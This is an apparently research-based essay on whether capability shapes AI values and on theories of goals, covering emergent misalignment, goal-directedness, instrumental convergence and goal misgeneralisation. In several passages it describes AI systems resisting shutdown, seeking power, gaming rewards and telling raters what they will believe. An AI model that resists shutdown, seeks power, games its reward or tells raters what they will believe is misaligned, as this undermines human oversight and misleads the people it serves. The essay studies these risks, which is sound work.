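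The models' agreement may not mean that they have found answers philosophers missed. In *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, Shi and Haupt (2026) had seven models impersonate 277 real philosophers and predict their answers. The models produced a consensus that doesn't exist among the philosophers, partly because they gave mostly similar answers for specialists in the same field. The same tendency could make models agree when they are asked for their own views.

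An accurate average can hide this problem. In *Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025), a language model impersonated 384 physicists and 151 philosophers of science and answered questions about scientific realism, roughly the view that successful theories describe the world as it really is. Its average answers were close to the human ones, though they leaned less towards realism. But if half of a group strongly accepts a claim and half strongly rejects it, a model that answers "undecided" for everyone will match the average while getting every individual wrong.

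It is also hard to tell whether a model is expressing its own opinions or imitating people who have opinions. In an informal test in January 2025, *How different LLMs answered PhilPapers 2020 survey* asked five models, "How would you answer these philosophical questions if you had opinions on them?" One replied that time has no privileged present and that it would sacrifice one person to save several in the trolley problem. A novelist could answer such a question as a character without sharing any of the character's views. More capable models may be better at answering in character, so their answers could become more polished and consistent without showing what guides their behaviour.

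Newcomb's problem is one of the few topics on which researchers have studied both the ability and the opinions of AI models. In *A dataset of questions on decision-theoretic reasoning in Newcomb-like problems*, Oesterheld, Cooper and colleagues (2024) asked models some questions with undisputed answers, such as what a particular decision theory recommends, and others on which decision theorists disagree. Models that did better on the undisputed questions were more favourable to evidential decision theory, which recommends taking one box. Newer models have since replaced all the models tested, so the finding may not hold for current systems.

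If greater ability brought models closer to the ablest humans, we might have expected more capable models to choose two boxes in Newcomb's problem, as most of the decision theorists in the 2020 survey did. Instead, the models' view was closer to the usual one on LessWrong, which is to take one box. That could be because evidential decision theory is correct, or because the online discussions that models learn from contain many arguments for one box. We can't tell which from the models' answers alone.

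On broader cultural questions, models lean in the same direction as people with high test scores. Tunguz, an investor who writes about technology, describes a test in which The Economist gave 25 models the World Values Survey, a questionnaire used to compare moral beliefs across about 100 countries. Most of the models gave secular and individualist answers, and in humans, higher intelligence is weakly linked to lower religiosity and less traditional values. This similarity gives some support to the comparison with gifted people, but it could also come from the training data. Educated people in rich countries wrote much of the text that models learn from, and they often give similar answers. The 25 models also differed surprisingly widely from one another, which wouldn't happen if ability had already led them all to one outlook.

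### Shared text and similar training

Pre-training on the same text can make models agree, but companies also train their models to behave in similar ways afterwards. Nearly all of them want an assistant that is helpful, polite and unwilling to assist with serious crimes. The companies with the most capable models also tend to have the most money to spend on this training. More capable models would then get more training in good behaviour, so ability and good values would be correlated even if ability had no effect on values.

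Myers and Everett's experiments showed that people expect smarter machines to be kinder. The two accept that more capable current models tend to match human moral intuitions better, but they attribute this largely to deliberate safety work. They argue that a capable model without such training, or one retrained to remove its effects, would not behave as well. They didn't test this, but it fits the way companies build models. It also means that people could be right to trust today's more capable models a little more but wrong about the reason. They would then trust a very capable model too much if a company released it without the usual safety training.

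Takemoto tried to account for improvements in training by including each model's release date in the analysis. Once size was taken into account, newer models were no closer to human judgement than older ones. This is some evidence that size itself matters, or at least that general progress in training isn't the whole explanation. But 95 per cent of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, which left little time for training methods to change. Release dates also wouldn't show whether companies spend more on training their largest models than their small ones. Takemoto mostly used models already trained to follow instructions, because models fresh from pre-training often give unusable answers, so the results can't show what size would do without that later training.

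Ajayi and colleagues included one model that had only been pre-trained, GLM-4.5 Base. It passed their consistency test 10.1 per cent of the time, while a further-trained version of GLM-4.5 passed 79.5 per cent of the time. The scoring method may explain much of this gap. They scored the base model by the probabilities it gave to each answer, so even a drop from 0.62 to 0.61 would count as a failure. The trained models usually gave the same answer every time, which left less room for such small drops. On a measure that forgives small reversals, the two versions scored about the same (0.964 and 0.957, where 1 is perfect). Pre-training had apparently given the base model a rough ranking of outcomes, and we can't tell from this comparison how much later training improved it.

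### Changing a model's values but not its ability

We can learn more about cause and effect by changing the values of a single model. Betley, Tan and colleagues did this by accident in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They further trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't warn the user. The examples didn't discuss ethics or politics, yet the retrained model began to express hostility to humans and give harmful advice in conversations unrelated to code. On a selected set of questions, it did so in about 20 per cent of its answers, while the original model never did.

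The effect depended on the apparent reason for the flawed code. In a second version of the examples, the code was the same, but the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. A model trained on this version showed almost none of the hostility. This may be because people who secretly sabotage others' work in stories and news reports tend to be malicious in other ways too, so a model that learns to act like a saboteur may also pick up those other traits.

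The effect isn't specific to code. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced it by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement to take up dangerous sports. It is also fairly easy to undo. Researchers at OpenAI reported in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that training on a few hundred good examples was enough to restore a model's normal behaviour.

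The retrained models kept most of their general ability, so two models can be about equally capable and express very different values. This is strong evidence against the idea that a certain level of ability fixes a model's values, at least at the levels reached so far. It doesn't refute Aaronson's more modest claim that intelligence makes good values more likely. The retrained GPT-4o still gave acceptable answers to the selected questions about 80 per cent of the time, and a defender of Aaronson could say that its old values limited the change. But those values could equally be left over from OpenAI's original training.

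Training can also change a model's values in ways most people would welcome. Mazeika and colleagues used census data to simulate an assembly of American citizens, then retrained a model to share the assembly's preferences. The model became less politically biased, even on scenarios that weren't part of its training. As with the insecure code, a small amount of training broadly changed the model's values without anyone having to make it more or less intelligent.

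### From words to conduct

All of this evidence concerns what models say or choose in imaginary cases. Gifted people's answers to questionnaires didn't always match their behaviour, and the same could be true of models. Mazeika and colleagues found some connection between the two, although their test also measured only answers. When they asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option they had given the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

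Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models would work harder for outcomes they preferred. They measured seven models' preferences about religions, animal species, countries and policies. The models then wrote essays, grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and translated texts from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would pay for a certain outcome, such as saving the lives of people of some nationality, if the model's work won. One version promised an outcome from the top third of the model's ranking, and the other promised one from the bottom third. A panel of other language models judged which piece of work was better, without knowing what the prompt had promised.

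When the models worked for a preferred outcome, their work won 51.2 per cent of the time, which is not significantly different from half. They were capable of better work, because they won 76.8 per cent of the time when Zhou and Ackerman added a passage urging them to make an effort. The sponsor did have some effect, since the models did worse work than usual when winning would pay for something harmful, and won only 40.5 per cent of the time.

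So a preference that shows up clearly in forced choices may have no influence on a model's work. This makes the ten-to-one exchange rate between American and Japanese lives less alarming, though the preference may still be real. A conscientious writer might prefer that her prize money go to a cat shelter rather than a dog shelter, and still write equally well for either. Companies had probably trained their models to avoid the harmful outcomes, which may be why those outcomes affected the work when the models' less intended preferences did not.

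A model's choices seem to be a better guide to its later behavior than its stated preferences. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) gave models decisions with uncertain outcomes and inferred their preferences from the actions they chose. The inferred preferences described the models' later actions substantially better than the stated ones did. This matters for whether models converge on the same values, because 20 models could give the same answers about fairness and still treat people differently.

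### Separating ability from training

To find out whether ability itself affects values, researchers could train small and large models on the same text and then teach half of each group different values. Suppose they train some models to be generous and others to be selfish, and afterwards measure how often each model acts generously. These made-up percentages show three possible results:

| What ability does | Small model, generous training | Large model, generous training | Small model, selfish training | Large model, selfish training |
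|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes models more generous | 60 | 80 | 40 | 60 |
| Helps models learn whatever values they are taught | 60 | 80 | 40 | 20 |
| Has no effect | 60 | 60 | 40 | 40 |

If ability makes models more generous, the large model should be more generous than the small one even when both have had selfish training. If ability only helps models learn their lessons, the large model should be more selfish than the small one. But when both models have had generous training, both explanations predict that the large one will be more generous. Companies train nearly all their assistants to be helpful and considerate, so most of the available data come from models with generous training. A study of 75 existing models can therefore show a clear trend without showing what caused it.

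Existing experiments cover parts of this design. The insecure-code experiment compared models of similar ability with different training, and found very different values. Studies of one company's small and large models approximate the other half by comparing models of different ability with similar training, but companies rarely say whether they trained all sizes in exactly the same way. Larger Llama models were closer to the average human than smaller ones, which fits both the first and second rows of the table.

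Giving a model time to reason is another way to make it more capable without changing its training. Ajayi and colleagues' results above show that reasoning made all three versions of GPT-5.4 more consistent. But it made the trained version of GLM-4.5 less consistent, lowering its score from 79.5 to 70.7 per cent. They measured only how consistent the models' preferences were. A test of whether reasoning improves values would have to check whether a model trained to be selfish becomes more generous when it has longer to think.

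The experiment would also need several models of each type, because two training runs can turn out differently by chance. Researchers should test the models on real tasks in several contexts, since answers to a single questionnaire could depend on its setting. They should also compare more than two levels of ability, in case an effect appears only above some threshold. Training large models many times is expensive, and deliberately making a very capable model selfish could be dangerous, so the first experiments would probably use fairly small models, and their results might not hold for much larger ones.

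Even if the large models became more generous despite selfish training, they might have learned generosity from their pre-training text, since a larger model could have absorbed more of what people have written about kindness. To test whether models can discover moral truths through intelligence alone, researchers would have to remove moral ideas from that text and see whether more capable models still worked them out. This would be extremely difficult because people can hardly write about each other without suggesting who behaved well or badly.

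## What would a general theory of goals have to explain?

Experiments on language models can show what a certain kind of training did to those models, but we would need a general theory of goals to predict the goals of a machine nobody has built yet. The theory would have to explain which systems have goals, what form those goals take, and how a system's design and history determine what it pursues. Nobody has such a theory, but philosophers, economists and computer scientists have worked out parts of one.

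### What it is to have a goal

In the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view, a system has goals to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by assuming that it has beliefs and goals and acts sensibly in view of them. He called this way of predicting behaviour the "intentional stance". Someone who has never seen a chess program's code can predict many of its moves by assuming that it wants to win, whereas saying that a car doesn't want to start doesn't help us predict anything.

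Under Armstrong's simpler test, which he admits is informal, an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. If a machine ends up making ice cream in any circumstances, we can assume that ice cream is among its goals. But a marble also passes this test without having a goal, because it ends up at the bottom of a bowl wherever in the bowl it is released. In 1890 the psychologist William James suggested a stricter test, which is whether something finds a way round an obstacle. Iron filings drawn towards a magnet just press against a card put in their way, whereas Romeo finds a way round a wall built between him and Juliet. Even this leaves borderline cases, such as a thermostat that keeps a room at 20 degrees whether or not the window is open, so it may be better to treat having a goal as a matter of degree.

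MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea into a number. They imagine a mouse with a piece of cheese to its left or its right, each equally likely. Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. Someone who knows nothing about its goals can only give each direction a probability of 50 per cent, while someone who assumes that it wants cheese but makes mistakes can give the right direction 80 per cent. They score each forecaster by the average logarithm of the probability given to what the mouse actually does:

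- no goal assumed: ln 0.5 = −0.69
- goal assumed: 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50

The improvement, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness towards cheese. A mouse that moved at random would score 0, and one that always found the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two directions. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because its behaviour is just as easy to predict from where the cheese is.

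The same behaviour can fit several goals. MacDermott and colleagues simulated an agent that crosses a grid beside a cliff to reach a target area. When they enlarged the target from one square to four, the agent's measured goal-directedness towards it fell, since reaching a larger target is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to. But the score stayed high when a computer searched for the utility function that best predicted the agent's moves. The agent always went to the nearest target squares, so it seemed to want those squares in particular.

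They also prove that behaviour can't always separate final goals from instrumental ones. If an agent can affect next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, its score for pursuing tomorrow's state must be at least as high as its score for pursuing next week's. A saver who puts money aside every day to buy a house may therefore look just like a miser. This seriously limits what we could learn about a superintelligence's final goals from its behaviour.

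A low score on this measure can also mean that the agent is clumsy and not that it doesn't care. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compare what a system achieves with what it could achieve if it used all its relevant abilities:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result)

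One of their tasks was to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, after measuring the blocks with an unreliable ruler. Suppose random towers average 15 centimetres, a model could average 17 if it measured as well as it can, and its towers actually average 16.5. The model has gained 1.5 of a possible 2 centimetres over random towers, so its score is 0.75. Most of the eight models they tested in the spring of 2025 fell short of full goal-directedness, often because they took too few measurements. Newer models may do better. The method also requires the experimenters to give the system its goal, so it can't reveal a goal that nobody knew about.

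Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective. A mouse in a maze might want this piece of cheese, any piece of cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and all three goals predict the same steps. If the maze has no cheese, every path is equally good for a cheese-seeker, so even random wandering fits the goal. They conclude that a score only measures how well a formal model fits the system.

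They are right that the score depends on what we decide to measure. But a car's speed also depends on what we measure it against, and its speed relative to the road is still a fact. Further experiments can remove some of the ambiguity. For instance, we could offer the mouse bread and see whether it loses interest. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines such changes to the environment with attempts to read information from a model's internal states. Reading those states could help if two goals lead to the same behaviour in every test but to different internal states.

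### What form goals take

The standard account of goals comes from a theorem that John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. It concerns an agent's preferences between lotteries, which give each possible outcome some probability. It assumes four things about these preferences:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent.
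- Transitivity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to it as B.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C.

If all four hold, we can give every outcome a utility such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Suppose the agent likes cake best, then fruit, then nothing. We give cake a utility of 1 and nothing a utility of 0. If the agent finds fruit exactly as good as a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of cake and a 30 per cent chance of nothing, fruit has a utility of 0.7. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, like the zero point and the size of a degree on a temperature scale, but once we have made it, the agent's preferences determine every other utility.

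The theorem doesn't limit what the agent wants, so the outcomes could be desserts or numbers of paperclips. It also doesn't imply that the agent stores a list of utilities. Armstrong distinguishes a prescriptive utility function, which programmers write into a machine, from a descriptive one, which only summarises preferences that an agent already has. Programmers can simply replace a prescriptive function with another, as they can with AIXI's reward, but they can't do this with a descriptive one.

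The usual argument that an agent's preferences should satisfy these conditions is that the agent will lose out if they don't. The earlier case of the agent with circular preferences among drinks is a "money pump". Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay £1 to exchange what it has for an option it prefers. It starts with C and £10.

1. A trader offers B in exchange for C and £1. The agent accepts and has B and £9.
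2. The trader offers A in exchange for B and £1. The agent accepts and has A and £8.
3. The trader offers C in exchange for A and £1. The agent accepts and has C and £7.

The agent now has the option it started with and £3 less, although it regarded every trade as an improvement. Some writers on AI conclude that training or competition would eliminate such agents, so any sufficiently advanced machine would maximise expected utility. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, describes this argument but is sceptical of it. An agent that foresaw all three offers could refuse the first, and an agent that never met the trader would lose nothing.

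In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley raised a deeper objection, about completeness. Someone might have no preference between a career as a surgeon and one as a violinist, yet not be exactly indifferent, because a £100 bonus for becoming a surgeon wouldn't settle the matter. A trader could try to exploit this by persuading her to swap surgery with the bonus for the violin, and then the violin for surgery without the bonus. She has no preference against either swap, but together they cost her £100. Thornley points out that she can avoid the loss by never choosing an option worse than one she has already turned down. She may then take the first swap but must refuse the second.

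Nobody can exploit her in this way, yet no utility function fits her preferences. A utility function would have to give the violin the same number as surgery with the bonus and surgery without it, although she prefers surgery with the bonus. After the first swap, she acts exactly like someone who prefers the violin to surgery without the bonus, but if she had begun with a different offer, she might have acted as if she had the opposite preference. An agent can therefore avoid losses without having complete preferences, and a theory of goals should allow for machines with incomplete ones.

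The theorem also puts few limits on behaviour until we decide what counts as an outcome. If an outcome can be a complete history of trades, we can describe the agent in the money pump as a perfect utility maximiser by giving a utility of 1 to the exact series of trades it makes and 0 to every other series. A stone is also a perfect maximiser if lying still has a utility of 1. MacDermott and colleagues find the same problem with their measure, because any agent whose behaviour isn't random gets the maximum score for pursuing its own actions.

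Describing outcomes too simply causes the opposite problem. A polite guest may take the medium slice of cake when offered a small, a medium and a large one, but the small slice when offered only a small and a medium one. Her choices are inconsistent if we describe the outcomes only by the size of her slice, but consistent if we also include whether it was the biggest one available.

MacDermott and colleagues suggest two ways to exclude trivial goals. We can consider only goals about the state of the world, leaving out the agent's own actions, or we can penalise complicated utility functions. But some people do care about how they act, for example about never telling a lie. And a utility function's complexity depends on the language we write it in, as it does in Solomonoff's prior. With a better theory, we could tell which distinctions a particular system can make and which ones affect what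 it does.

### Which goals recur

Even if we don't know an agent's final goals, we may be able to guess some of its subgoals. Omohundro called the useful subgoals he listed "basic drives" and argued in 2008 that advanced AI systems would have them unless their designers explicitly counteracted them. Bostrom thinks the word "drive" is misleading, since people can have a good reason to do something, such as filing a tax return, without having a drive to do it.

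Bostrom's own version is the instrumental convergence thesis, which states that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue some of the same instrumental goals, because these would increase an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations. Armstrong notes that these goals resemble what the philosopher John Rawls called "primary goods", such as income and liberty, which are useful to people whatever their plans in life.

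A small example shows why we might expect this. An agent can go left, which leads to a single end state A, or right, which lets it choose later between end states B, C and D. We know nothing about its goal, so we draw the values of the four states independently from the same continuous distribution. Ties then have a probability of zero, so each state has a 1/4 chance of being the best, and going right is the best choice for three-quarters of random goals. If going left means being switched off, the agent has a reason to avoid that under all of those goals.

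In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues proved much more general theorems of this kind for agents that move between states and collect rewards. Their theorems rely on symmetry and don't require the values to be independent. Any four different values can be assigned to A, B, C and D in 24 ways, and in 18 of these the highest value belongs to B, C or D. In environments with the right symmetries, most ways of assigning rewards therefore make it best to keep more options open.

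But the 3/4 figure depends on how we count the states. Suppose B, C and D differ only in the colour of the agent's casing. Most goals we can think of would give all three the same value, so the chance that going right is best would fall to 1/2.

The example also assumes that keeping options open carries no risk. Suppose the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and going right carries a risk p of complete failure, which is worth 0. The best of three such values averages 3/4, so a random agent goes right with probability (1 − p) × 3/4. That probability is 75 per cent with no risk, 50 per cent with a risk of one in three, and 30 per cent with a risk of 60 per cent. A machine that had to fight its developers to stay switched on might face a risk like that.

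The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow argued in 2024 that instrumental rationality supports much less than Bostrom claims. He considered agents with randomly chosen desires and found that they tend to favour choices that leave less to chance, preserve their desires and give them more choices later. He found no such tendency towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources. He also warned, in a passage that Tarsney quotes, against making the thesis true by definition. If "power" means the ability to pursue your ends without giving anything up, then power is bound to be useful, but real opportunities to gain power usually require giving something up.

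Tarsney tries to rescue what is right in the thesis by defining power without mentioning the agent's goals. An agent has more power, in his sense, if it can bring about a wider range of lotteries over outcomes. He then considers an agent that maximises expected utility and has a random utility function, with only three restrictions: no outcome is more likely than another to get a high utility, no utility function is ruled out in advance, and the agent isn't indifferent between all outcomes. How strongly such an agent favours power depends on what "a wider range" means:

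| What the more powerful option offers | How likely a random agent is to choose it |
|---|---|
| Every lottery the other option offers, plus some others | More likely than not |
| Every lottery the other option offers, with room to adjust it in any direction | Practically certain |
| Every lottery the other option offers, plus some others, once we swap some outcomes | At least as likely as not |
| Every lottery the other option offers, with room to adjust it in any direction, once we swap some outcomes | More likely than not |

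The results help to explain why an agent would want to survive. If it stays alive, it can still do nothing and let happen whatever would have happened without it. Survival therefore gives it every lottery that death does, and usually others. Similarly, an agent that gets free information can always ignore it. Tarsney accepts that these arguments idealise. For example, someone might take control of a surviving machine and use it against its own goal, in which case it might have done better to delete itself.

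Most real choices offer some possibilities and close off others, so we often can't say which option gives more power. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. The first option lets an agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each. An agent that is happy with every outcome except one is certain to get a good outcome with the first option, but has only a 5/6 chance with the second. An agent that is happy with only one outcome has a 1/3 chance of getting it with the first option and a 1/2 chance with the second. Which option a random agent prefers therefore depends on how easy it is to please. Tarsney uses this kind of case to prove that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict the choices of all random agents.

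He argues that the thesis is most informative about agents that could gain absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent that maximises expected utility would prefer another option to absolute power, and nearly absolute power would be nearly as attractive. In a world of many rivals of similar strength, the drawbacks of seeking power would matter more, and the thesis would be less informative.

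All these calculations treat an agent's goals as random, but developers might train a system to dislike seeking power. *investigating the role of agency in ai x risk* makes the related point that the strength of such claims depends on which goals superintelligent agents are likely to have and how rational they are. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, starts instead from a system's actual purpose. He uses Aristotle's idea of hypothetical necessity, which concerns the conditions something must meet to serve its purpose. For example, a saw has to be hard in order to cut wood. Similarly, a delivery robot has to keep its battery charged, but it doesn't need to control a bank.

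If we know a system's purpose, this approach gives more specific predictions than assuming its goals are random. Fourie concludes that people should manage instrumental goals as normal features of advanced AI and not expect to eliminate them. Developers could also change the purpose so that it requires less, for example by giving a system one hour to finish its task instead of ten years.

### Where goals come from

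We usually can't look up a trained system's purpose. Training changes a system according to how well it behaves, so it doesn't distinguish between goals that lead to the same behaviour. Fourie describes two ways a system can end up with a goal its designers didn't intend.

The reward may be wrong. It may measure the right things but weigh them badly, as when a self-driving taxi is rewarded too much for speed and too little for safety. It may measure a substitute, such as how often people click on a video instead of how much they enjoy it. Or it may cover too little, as when it measures pollution in one district but the designers care about the whole city.

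Even with the right reward, the system may learn a different goal that happened to earn the same reward during training, a problem called "goal misgeneralisation". In a 2022 experiment, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a program to play a video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the program still avoided obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the right-hand end, so it had not learned the goal they had rewarded.

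If the training had consisted of 1,000 levels, a program whose goal was the coin and one whose goal was the right-hand end would each have got the reward 1,000 times. The training record is equally likely under either goal, so by Bayes' rule it gives us no reason to favour either. If the designers had moved the coin in just 20 of the levels, a program that always ran to the right could have missed up to 20 rewards. Whether that small difference would have been enough to make the program pursue the coin depends on how much harder it is for the program to recognise a coin than to keep moving right.

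Evolution has produced similar cases. Newly hatched sea turtles crawl towards the brightest part of the horizon, which on a natural beach at night is usually over the sea. Hatchlings that reached the water were more likely to survive, whether they were drawn to the sea itself or only to the light. On a beach with street lamps, many crawl inland and die. Being attracted to light probably takes a simpler nervous system than recognising the sea, which may be why the turtles evolved it.

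This suggests that learners tend to acquire whichever suitable goal is easiest for them to represent. But "easiest" may mean different things for a turtle and a neural network. Evolution changes genes, and an animal may then learn for years before it has any offspring, while developers adjust a network's parameters directly in response to its behaviour. The goals a system learned earlier could also affect which ones it learns later. We need a theory of how much each of these factors matters before we can predict which goal a system will acquire.

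The number of goals that fit the same training can be enormous. Suppose a system could meet ten kinds of situation that never came up in training, and could behave in two ways in each. Then 2¹⁰, or 1,024, patterns of behaviour all fit its training record. Most would look bizarre, and a learner with any preference for simple rules would be unlikely to acquire them. But one plausible alternative is enough to cause trouble. If human raters reward an assistant for good answers, it might learn to give correct answers or to give answers that the raters will believe. These two goals lead to the same answers whenever the raters can check them, but may lead to different answers when they can't.

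Two goals that lead to the same behaviour can also start to lead to different behaviour when a system becomes more capable. Suppose a cleaning robot gets a reward for every gram of dirt it picks up. A simple robot can earn the reward only by cleaning the floor, so it behaves the same way whether its goal is a clean floor or picking up as much dirt as possible. A more capable robot could empty its bag onto the carpet and pick up the same dirt again. If its goal is to pick up dirt, its behaviour would now change even though its goal hasn't. A superintelligence would have many more such opportunities, so good behaviour in less capable systems is limited evidence about how it would behave.

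MacDermott and colleagues suggest that experimenters could distinguish a system's true goals from spurious ones by changing the circumstances, because a true goal should still predict the system's behavior. The experiment with the moved coin worked this way. But experimenters have to think of the relevant change first, and a superintelligence might find possibilities that never occurred to them.

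### How goals combine

A person can want both to finish a report and to go to the cinema, but so far we have treated an agent as having a single goal. A company contains people with different goals and can still seem to have goals of its own. In 2025, the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed looking for a "scale-free" theory of agency that would describe the parts of a mind, a whole person, a company and a country in the same terms.

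Ngo starts from two existing theories, expected utility maximisation and active inference. He criticises expected utility maximisation for keeping beliefs and goals apart, even though agents form both from the same concepts. Active inference is a neuroscience theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input. When a prediction is wrong, the brain can either revise it or act to make it come true. For example, someone who firmly predicts that they will be holding a cup moves their hand until they are holding it. Predictions that are too rigid to revise therefore work as goals. But Ngo thinks active inference doesn't yet explain how the goals within one agent compete and bargain with each other.

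The usual way to combine agents that maximise expected utility comes from a theorem by John Harsanyi. Under certain assumptions, the group must maximise a weighted average of its members' utilities. Ngo uses an example about cake to show why this can be a problem. Suppose Ana and Ben share ten cakes, and each person's utility is the number of cakes they get. If Ana's weight is 0.6 and Ben's is 0.4, giving all ten cakes to Ana scores 6, while an equal split scores 5. If their weights are equal, every division scores 5, so the group doesn't care whether Ben gets five cakes or none. They could toss a coin for all the cakes, but the loser would have a strong reason to break the agreement.

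The example depends on a tenth cake being worth as much as the first. If utility is the square root of the number of cakes and the weights are equal, an equal split scores about 2.24 and giving all the cakes to one person scores about 1.58. A reader of Ngo's proposal raised this objection. Ngo accepted it but replied that real agents would still have reasons to lie about what they want and to back out once a deal stopped benefiting them.

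Ngo therefore suggests that agents should agree on a procedure that rewards honesty. For example, if one person cuts a cake and the other chooses a piece, neither has to trust the other. He imagines a mind whose parts would similarly bet on what will happen, bid for the right to carry out their plans, and vote on what the plans should achieve. He calls this "coalitional agency" and describes it as a rough sketch of a theory.

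A mind that decides by majority vote among its parts can have circular preferences even if none of the parts does. Suppose one part ranks A above B above C, another ranks B above C above A, and a third ranks C above A above B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C and two prefer C to A, so the trader from the money pump can take this mind's money. Ngo favours a different rule, in which each option's chance of winning equals its share of the vote. Here, A, B and C would each have a one-in-three chance. This gives the parts a reason to look for a compromise they all prefer to the gamble, but, as Ngo acknowledges, it also gives them a reason to begin with extreme demands.

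Critics have asked whether such a coalition would last. Two machines that merged would want a deal that neither could improve on without making the other worse off. One critic argues that such deals usually turn the pair into a single agent that maximises expected utility. If so, a coalition may be only a step towards an agent with an ordinary utility function. The dishonesty and broken promises that Ngo worries about would make this less likely, but nobody has shown which outcome to expect.

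*Hierarchical Agency* makes a demand similar to Ngo's, for a mathematical theory in which a group of agents is itself an agent. A theory in which agents vote and produce only a contract would not be enough. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) comes closer by treating each agent as a probability distribution, because combining several distributions gives another one. Suppose one part of a mind gives an action a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.5. Averaging the probabilities gives 0.7 for the whole mind, while combining their logarithms with equal weight gives 0.75. If the second part instead gives the action a probability of 0, averaging gives 0.45 but the logarithmic method gives 0, so every part has a veto. For a system with one cruel tendency and one kind one, the choice of method could determine whether it ever acts cruelly.

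A theory also has to explain the behavior of agents that respond to each other. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine two mice competing for one piece of cheese. If one mouse walks away from the cheese, it may have a poor sense of smell, or it may be trying to mislead the other. To tell which, we would have to know what each mouse thinks the other will do, and the calculations quickly become too large to carry out.

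Whether one agent's power threatens another's depends on how compatible their goals are. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, each willing to accept any topping that another asks for. Each has absolute power over the pizza, and nobody has lost anything. If they want different toppings and refuse to give way, one can be sure of getting their choice only if the others can't stop them. A superintelligence that sought power would therefore be most dangerous to us if it wanted something we would try to prevent.

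A scale-free theory might also fail to explain why some groups act as one agent and others don't. One critic of Ngo's proposal suggests that selection explains the difference. Ants in a colony mostly cooperate because the colony survives or dies as a whole, and a company can plan ten years ahead if no rival could bankrupt it sooner. If so, it would matter for AI systems whether developers select copies individually or select whole teams of copies by their joint results.

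### Predictions from a design and a training history

Bostrom suggests predicting a superintelligence's motives from its designers' intentions, from the human brain they copied (if they copied one) or from instrumental convergence. None of these covers a machine whose designers rewarded one thing and got something slightly different. To predict that machine's motives, we would need to reason from the details of its training.

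For the video game, a theory should have predicted, before anyone moved the coin, how likely the program was to run past it. It should also have predicted how many training levels the designers would have had to change to make the program seek the coin. For the cleaning robot, it should predict how capable the robot must become before it starts emptying its bag onto the carpet. Someone who knew only that both programs were good at their tasks could not make any of these predictions.

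The theory should also predict what a system would do with opportunities it never had in training. It should predict what risks the system would take to gain more resources, given its likely goals, how far ahead it plans and what it already has. It should also be able to predict that some systems will not seek power at all. Eric Drexler, an engineer who writes about future technology, has suggested that superintelligence could consist of many narrow services, each performing a particular task. Together, these services might design better computers than any human team could, even if none of them had a goal beyond its current task.

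Researchers could test such a theory on small systems. One team would train several hundred, varying the design, the rewards and the order of the training examples. Another team would see the designs and training records, but not the finished systems, and would write down a probability for each thing a system might do in a new situation. The experimenters could score these forecasts with the logarithmic rule that MacDermott and colleagues use for the mouse. For comparison, they should also score the forecasts of people who simply ask what a clever and decent person would do in the system's place. Some systems should be trained with rewards for goals no human has, because those people would seem to be better forecasters than they are if all the systems were ordinary helpful assistants.
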